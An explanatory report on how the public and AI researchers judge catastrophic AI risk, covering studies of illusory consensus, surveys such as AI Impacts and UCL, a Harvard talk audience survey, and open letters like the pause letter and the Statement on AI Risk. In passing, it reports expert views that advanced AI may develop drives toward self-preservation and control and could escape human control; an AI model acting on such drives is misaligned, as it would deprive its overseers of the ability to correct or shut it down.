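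Most of these experiments stopped at four or five items, while someone who follows AI news may see dozens. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues therefore showed 132 people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The posts quoted either the same expert each time or a new one. After the first four favourable posts, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, had the same pattern of results. These results are more encouraging, but the participants saw all the posts in one sitting, which made a recurring name easy to notice. People see articles about AI over months, and the Princeton result suggests that they lose track of sources much sooner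 than that.

### Is it a mistake to trust a much-cited source?

If four journalists each look for the best person to ask about AI risk and all choose the same researcher, their choice is evidence that the researcher is good. Similarly, Chad's answer adds evidence if he checks Beth's logic before copying it. Alister and colleagues note that a source that has persuaded several people may be more reliable than one that has persuaded nobody else, and some of Connor Desai's participants gave this as their reason. Yousif and colleagues used student essays partly because students are less able than journalists to vet an economist, but they acknowledge that even students might have picked the most persuasive source.

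Trusting agreement can be reasonable too. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) used simulations and mathematical arguments to show that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and competent, if their estimates are independent and unbiased. In six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain, participants drew the same conclusion.

These defences concern whether the claim is true, but someone who wants to know how many experts hold a view should still count a much-quoted expert only once. Journalists also choose people to quote for other reasons, such as how quickly they answer the phone or how well they came across in someone else's article.

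Online discussion can distort the picture further, because people share dissent more readily than agreement. *Here's Your Evidence* (Efstratiou et al., 2024) compared COVID-19 research papers with the tweets that linked to them. Among the papers that clearly supported or opposed a view, such as that vaccines work, the researchers calculated the share that dissented. They did the same for the tweets, then divided the tweets' share by the papers' share. If 5% of the papers and 25% of the tweets dissented, for example, the ratio would be 5. The actual ratios ranged from about 2 to 10. The study didn't measure what readers concluded from the tweets, but anyone who judged scientific opinion by their feed would have seen far more dissent than the papers contained.

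### Telling people that experts agree

Instead of leaving people to guess, one can tell them what experts think. Climate researchers have studied this in most detail. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model in 2015. The model predicts a chain of effects when people learn that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet:

1. They raise their estimate of how many scientists agree.
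2. They become more confident that warming is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more.
3. These changes make them more supportive of public action.

In the original experiment, with about 1,100 Americans, the message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 points. The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and argued that people who saw the message did not differ reliably from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden's group answered with a study of more than 6,000 Americans that found small changes in belief.

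Van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccination in a 2022 meta-analysis. A single message stating the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile. Belief in the scientific claim itself rose by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 55th. In a 2024 test with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, a consensus message also corrected estimates of agreement and slightly increased belief and worry, but it did not directly increase support for public action.

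Critics and defenders of the model disagree mainly about how much learning what scientists think changes people's own views. Both accept that a clear percentage improves people's knowledge of what scientists think, which is all someone needs to identify an expert consensus. Hearing what experts think may also change behaviour in some cases. Efstratiou and colleagues cite evidence that telling people that doctors support COVID-19 vaccination increased uptake, but they warn that the effect may be weaker on highly political subjects.

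Messages about AI seldom have a figure like 97% to offer, because that number came from studies that counted how many climate scientists or papers took each position. An open letter about AI gives the number of people who signed, but not the number who could have. Even a correct percentage can mislead. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau found in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B* that consumers who hear that 90% of people prefer one product assume those people like it much more than the alternative, when the preference is more often slight. Someone who hears that most AI researchers see some risk of catastrophe could likewise wrongly conclude that most of them think the risk is large.

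### Who counts as an expert in the first place

Telling people what percentage of experts hold a view will not persuade those who don't accept these scientists as experts. In 2011 Kahan and two colleagues described fictional authors with excellent scientific credentials to 1,500 Americans and asked whether each was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The researchers varied only the position taken by the author who wrote about climate change. Participants who favoured equality and collective responsibility accepted him as an expert 88% of the time when he warned of high risk, but 47% of the time when he played the risk down. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, the figures were 23% and 86%.

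Someone who judges this way will remember mostly experts who agree with them, and may sincerely believe that most scientists do too. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (Efstratiou and De Cristofaro, 2022) reviews experiments that found similar behaviour, in which people judged research on capital punishment to be better done when they liked its conclusions.

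Kahan's study covered climate change, nuclear waste and handguns, which already divided Americans politically, and the same groups may not split in the same way over AI. But a person who distrusts AI companies can build a list of experts around Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and an enthusiast can build one around Yann LeCun. Both lists would contain eminent researchers, so neither person could tell from credentials that their list is incomplete.

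### What the public thinks AI experts believe

The climate experiments ask people to estimate what share of scientists agree, but surveys about AI more often ask people what they themselves think. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated a selection of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. The public may overestimate how worried experts are, or it may know what experts think and disagree. The survey didn't ask people what they thought experts believed, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

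In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement. The poll measured voters' own opinions. To learn how the signatures affect voters' beliefs about what experts think, a pollster would need to show the list of names to a random half of the sample and ask everyone how many AI researchers they think agree.

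### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of audience members at a public book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

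About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed anonymous surveys before and after. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. Both surveys asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges.

Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not move. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Those who knew least beforehand moved most:

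| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 |

(One more person, who had heard nothing before, also raised their estimate.)

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have better appreciated some of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answers, and if each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time by chance. The other eight may not have moved because they had already heard Soares's arguments, which would also fit the small movement among people who knew a great deal. The experts were also self-described, which is a weaker qualification than a reputation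 among colleagues.

The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, compared with 70% of voters in the YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Their average estimate of the risk was about 50%, while the median AI researcher gave 5% in answer to a similar question in 2023. They had chosen to attend an evening lecture with that title, so they represent only people who go to such lectures.

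Surveys of a self-selected audience can still show whether its members changed their minds, because each person's second answer is compared with their first. But forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator analysed the results. The talk probably raised many newcomers' estimates, at least for that evening. Neither survey included a question about what most AI researchers think, so it is unknown whether the talk also changed newcomers' idea of that.

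## What do AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk?

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%. In another large survey, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both results are based on thousands of answers, and each made headlines separately, so newspaper readers could conclude that the field is either alarmed or relaxed, depending on which result they saw.

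### Two questions about the same danger

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the first survey in October 2023. The team wrote to every author it could find contact details for at five leading conferences and one journal, about 20,000 people, and paid about $50 for a completed survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who responded.

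Everyone got a question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, with "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as one of the possible outcomes. The median respondent gave that outcome 5%. Everyone then got one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts allotted at random:

| What the respondent had to estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
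| The chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| The chance that AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% |

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the second survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In one open question, the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

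Both results can be true because one is a probability and the other is the share of people who rank a worry first. A researcher could see a 5% chance of disaster some decades away and be certain that people will use AI to spread lies before the next election. That researcher would answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL. If the whole field thought this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk.

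The AI Impacts data show signs of this pattern. More than half of respondents thought AI's effect on misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at least a third said the same of each of the eleven scenarios in the survey.

UCL's 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team had separate categories for answers about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is probably too high, because one answer could go into up to three categories and some people who mentioned control were thinking of ordinary bad decisions. But the total presumably leaves out answers about terrorists using AI to design a weapon, which would have been counted as malicious use.

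The UCL team's public summary for Responsible AI UK is headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". The survey result doesn't support that answer, because the question allowed only one choice and so couldn't measure concern about anything a respondent would have put second. Privacy got 4.0% and bias 4.5%, which doesn't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about either. The result can show that extinction isn't the field's main preoccupation, and O'Donovan and colleagues are right to contrast that with how much media attention extinction gets.

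The two results are still odd together. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anything else on the UCL list could plausibly cause. Researchers who believed their own 5% estimate and did this calculation would name extinction first. Either they care more about harms that are close and certain, or they don't act on their estimate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes its author's colleagues as agreeing that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one academic's impression, but it fits the two results.

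### How much weight the 5% can bear

The medians in the table above are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for that route was twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have produced groups with similar opinions. The wording probably affected the answers. People also tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

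Researchers' forecasts of AI progress vary even more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better than unaided humans, and the combined forecast was an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task better than humans would seem able to do every occupation too.

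Opinions also vary more widely than the median suggests. For the first wording, which 1,321 people answered, Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad one.

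AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the median was 5% again in 2023. This could reflect a settled judgment, or "5%" may be what researchers write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The second reading might explain why the median stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 even though the expected date for machines that beat humans at every task came forward by 13 years, which might have been expected to change estimates of the danger at least a little. Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, asked a similar question and got 2%.

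More worryingly, Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for them as "1 in X" and shown examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who saw the usual question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give about the same numbers as the rest, or somewhat higher ones, whereas one would expect more thought to lower an estimate that was only a mistake.

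The second reply is better, because it makes it unlikely that researchers privately believe the risk is one in a million. But it doesn't show that a typical researcher has a definite estimate of 5% rather than 2% or 10%, and Grace says people should treat the answers as rough.

### The quarrel over method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and ask how much we should worry, when a careful risk analysis would be more useful. Some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform humans at everything,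 an assumption not every researcher accepts.

This criticism is fair for the questions that contain the assumption, but the three direct questions about extinction don't. Their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, so the assumption can't have produced the headline number.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions didn't specify how humans might go extinct. But the only wording that suggested a mechanism, loss of control, received the highest median estimate.

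The critics also point out that AI Impacts has had funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, to reduce bias. She adds that she has written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction risk. The funding is a reason to examine the survey's questions closely, which anyone can do because AI Impacts has published them.

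O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking scientists for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace partly agrees, and says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But she defends the question because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. She also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it.

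A survey can show what researchers believe even if they are poor forecasters, but it matters whether they held the belief before being asked. Dietterich has a point here when he says that most respondents probably aren't doing a careful risk analysis.

### Who answered and who didn't

Most people who received either survey did not respond, so non-response bias may have distorted the results. This bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who do not.

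The two teams describe the response rates differently. Grace compares a rate of 15% for her survey with 4% for UCL's, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both UCL figures are right:

| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of those emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The best comparison is probably the share of people who finished each survey, which was 5.3% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. UCL offered no payment, and its team says people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

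A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer think like the people who don't. Grace has several reasons to believe that they do. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the word "extinction". Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough limit on the number of safety enthusiasts in the sample. Among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median estimate was also 5%.

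That last check is the most convincing, because it rules out a crowd of worried people pushing the number up. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who deliberately didn't take part, as Dietterich did. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that people with such motives might make up as much as 10% of non-respondents. She thinks this unlikely and says it would have only a small effect anyway.

Nonresponse could have a fairly large effect on the results. Around 17,000 people didn't respond, and 10% of them is 1,700, more than half the number who did. If those 1,700 were added to the sample and all gave a chance below 5%, the share of researchers giving 5% or more would fall from about 50% to about 31%. This is close to the worst case. The median might then be below 5%, but a large minority of researchers would still give 5% or more.

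Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, where many researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most unsolicited requests for work, and suspects that junior people, who get less email, are over-represented. UCL surveyed a broader group, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it, so its respondents are further from what most people mean by "AI researcher".

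### Other groups, other numbers

Several smaller surveys have put questions about catastrophe to other sorts of experts, and their answers range from 3% to 25%.

| Group | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar from AI, at any time | Median 5% |
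| Panel of 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses from AI with dangerous capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Leaders and thinkers on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to AI that seeks power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The panel thought that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

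"Catastrophic" sets a much lower bar here, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the 5%. A million deaths, about one person in 8,000, would qualify, and so would a $100 billion loss with no deaths. Environmental harm and unemployment are both among the risks that stay above 10% even if people take sensible precautions. The figures are averages, which a few very worried panellists can pull upwards. According to MIT Sloan, the experts included policy advisors and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They read each other's reasons between rounds, which clears up misunderstandings but means that their 272 final answers contain less independent evidence than 272 separate ones would.

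The highest number in the table comes from 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. The organisers invite people because they work on such risks, so the group is as self-selected as safety researchers are. The question covered extinction from any cause, so the estimates may also include risks such as nuclear war or an engineered plague. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The group's estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

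Averaging the four rows would be a mistake. The forecasters and the summit attendees may well disagree about AI, but they answered different questions, so the table can't show by how much.

Field's survey helps to explain the disagreement, because the beliefs of the experts it sampled fall into two groups. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, that future AIs won't have goals of their own, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and want to build it slowly. Across the whole sample, 51% agreed that such drives will emerge and 35% agreed that people can always turn the systems off.

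The first group was also less familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Field interprets this as a need for better explanations of the basic concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it's equally possible that worried people read the arguments, and a single survey can't separate the two.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies such as OpenAI and universities such as Princeton in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviewees are too few to represent AI researchers in general, and people can call a risk severe while thinking it improbable.

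Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress. In a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% probability that progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts on a panel thought a deadly AI-related global catastrophe was five times as likely in a world of rapid progress as in a world of slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into action first.

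### What a large majority agrees on

Few claims about catastrophic risk command the large majority that an expert consensus requires.

| Claim | Group | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | UCL, 2024 | 87% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field, 2025 | 77% |
| Scaling up current methods is unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AAAI, 2025 | 76% |
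| AGI is inevitable | UCL, 2024 | 51% |
| The chance of extinction or similar is at least 5% | AI Impacts, 2023 | About 50% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | Field, 2025 | 43% |
| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | UCL, 2024 | 3% |

AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work, though UCL did not define the term. The AAAI figure comes from a survey of 475 people. In the same survey, 77% said they would put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

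AI researchers are close to a consensus that catastrophic risk deserves their attention, though the 77% figure comes from a small sample that includes some of Field's own contacts. There is no consensus that a catastrophe is likely, and surveys of researchers at large suggest that most of them think it isn't. But there is also no consensus that the danger is imaginary, and more than a few researchers take it seriously.

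In Field's sample, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, so at least 20% must think both. That is a sensible position for someone who believes the danger is real but smaller than newspapers make it look. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues found a similar mixture in a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

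Researchers also disagreed about what to do. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 and found them more optimistic about the technology than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

### Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

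Outsiders often try to learn what researchers in a field believe by asking one of them. This works only if that person knows roughly what their colleagues think.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Respondents gave their own view of a list of contested statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. Their guesses were badly wrong on many of the statements. For example, 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%. Respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought ideas from linguistics were necessary for progress.

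In the same survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree with this even if they thought such a catastrophe was very unlikely.

Researchers probably overestimated support for scaling because they heard its supporters constantly. In 2022 those supporters worked at famous companies and produced the results that everyone talked about. The students who read one homeowner's opinion three times made a similar mistake. If experts learn what their field thinks from the same public signals as everyone else, a journalist who asks a researcher what "most people in AI" believe may hear their own coverage repeated. The researcher's own opinion is much better evidence of what the field believes, and a survey can collect many such opinions.

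### Most of these answers are old

Researchers gave the 5% figure in 2023 and the 3% figure in mid-2024. Field's survey, the AAAI survey and the Delphi study all predate 2026, and the February 2026 summit took place before most of that year's events.

AI Impacts has published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title adds "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The 2024 answers are about two years old.

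Expert views on AI can become outdated within two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 panel of experts who disagreed widely about whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter put it at around 30% or less. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. AAAI members' doubts about scaling also date from 2025 and may have become outdated just as quickly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) says that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are confident AI won't manage soon.

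Researchers' attitudes to policy may also have changed. In 2024, four in ten opposed developing AI "as quickly as possible". In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, which is a much stronger position. The two groups surveyed may differ, though, and a researcher who sees only a 5% chance of extinction may still want a slowdown.

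The change in the median estimate of extinction risk since 2023 is harder to guess. The median stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 while researchers' expectations about the pace of progress changed a great deal, so it may not have moved much since. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that rapid progress would make a deadly catastrophe five times as likely, and anyone who agrees with them and has seen AI's progress in 2026 has a reason to give a higher estimate.

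## What does a signed open letter show?

Most people never see a survey of AI researchers, but many have heard that famous scientists signed a letter. Five letters about advanced AI got wide press coverage between March 2023 and October 2026.

| Letter | What the signers endorsed | Number of names |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,100 at launch, later over 31,000 |
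| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Over 350 at launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | Over 800 at launch |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 on the first day, later over 1,300 |
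| Scientists' letter on AI security, October 2026 | An international body should set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks, and keep a record of failures | About 400 |

Of the five letters, only the Statement on AI Risk mentions extinction in the claim itself, so signatures on the other four can't simply be added to its total as evidence about extinction. Some people also signed more than one letter, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed four, and Geoffrey Hinton, who signed three.

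### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risks, published the pause letter shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies refused. Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI did not explain how verification would work. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The most alarming parts of the letter were questions, such as whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, so signers didn't have to commit to an answer.

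Anyone could sign online, and at first FLI barely checked who was signing. Sam Altman's and Bill Gates's names were near the top of the list before the press embargo lifted, but FLI's Anthony Aguirre told the news site Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that the first 1,800 or so names also included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. LeCun said publicly that he disagreed with the letter.

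The Future of Life Institute has since described stricter checks for open letters. It confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a member of staff review each name. It marks a signature as verified if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. These checks can show that a person signed, but not that the person knows much about AI.

The signatories included AI researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, but also Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and thousands of members of the public. Even if all of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted that year had signed, more than a third of the 31,000 names would have belonged to other people, and the real share must have been much larger.

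An open letter's citations, like its signatures, can make expert support look broader than it is. FLI cited 12 pieces of expert research in support of its letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Four of the cited experts, including Margaret Mitchell, objected to how FLI had used their work.

The people who refused to sign had different reasons. LeCun rejected the premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed because the letter asked for too little. Hinton was still at Google and later said he hadn't wanted to criticise the company until he had left. He also called a pause unrealistic, although he thought AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. Altman complained that FLI's letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause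 was needed. Counting everyone who didn't sign as a sceptic would wrongly group Yudkowsky and Hinton with LeCun.

### Why people signed it

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the signers what they had meant. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives.

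Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Few agreed with all or even most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described.

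The signers whom the students interviewed wanted to slow a reckless race and get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and a few talked about extinction. Every signer the students heard from agreed that the current speed of development was wrong. The South African computer scientist Benjamin Rosman said that people weigh up a document like this, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

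This was a student project for a course, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. Those with reservations may have been more likely to respond. But the students contacted early signers, many of whom FLI had approached personally, and who should have been among the most committed. If even they had doubts about the text, the 30,000 people who signed later are unlikely to have all agreed with every line.

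The pause letter was decent evidence that many people in and around AI thought the technology was moving too fast, but poor evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

### A sentence of 22 words

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that it was deliberately short because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. The statement drew signatures from Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

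Short texts attract more signatures because each added claim gives some people a reason not to sign. If a drafter shows a text to 1,000 researchers and each claim puts off 15% of those who would otherwise have signed, a text with one claim gets 850 signatures and a text with ten gets 197.

A short statement can attract more signatures than a detailed one, but each signature is weaker evidence that the signer is seriously worried. Suppose that 90% of researchers who think extinction is a serious risk would sign the short statement, as would 45% of those who think the risk is remote. Each signature then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the signer being seriously worried. If a detailed statement would attract 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others, the ratio would be 20.

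People sometimes sign long texts without agreeing with every claim, as Vardi did, so a signature doesn't show that the signer accepts the whole text. The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence, which leaves little room for partial agreement, and everyone who signed it had presumably read all of it.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk doesn't give a probability, a date, a cause or a remedy. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could reasonably sign it, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to make reducing that risk a priority. The signatories included Sam Altman, who carried on building the technology, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

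Some people still refused to sign the sentence, so signing it showed something about a person's views. LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, mostly because it didn't exist yet. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain project, argued that AI would be a key part of the solution to threats such as pandemics.

The Center for AI Safety listed AI scientists separately from other notable figures, which made its list easier to interpret than FLI's. But the 350 names at launch couldn't show how common the worry was. Judging by the AI Impacts survey later that year, readers could correctly infer that many AI researchers considered the risk worth attention, but not that most expected extinction, which the statement didn't imply.

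### A ban signed by a prince

FLI's second letter on this list, the Statement on Superintelligence, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. One was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely, a phrase someone would have to define before it could serve as a legal test. According to *FLI Urges Pause; Industry Issues Responsible AI Guidance*, over 800 public figures, scientists and celebrities signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell but also Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Meghan. FLI also let the public sign, and the number of signatures later passed 100,000.

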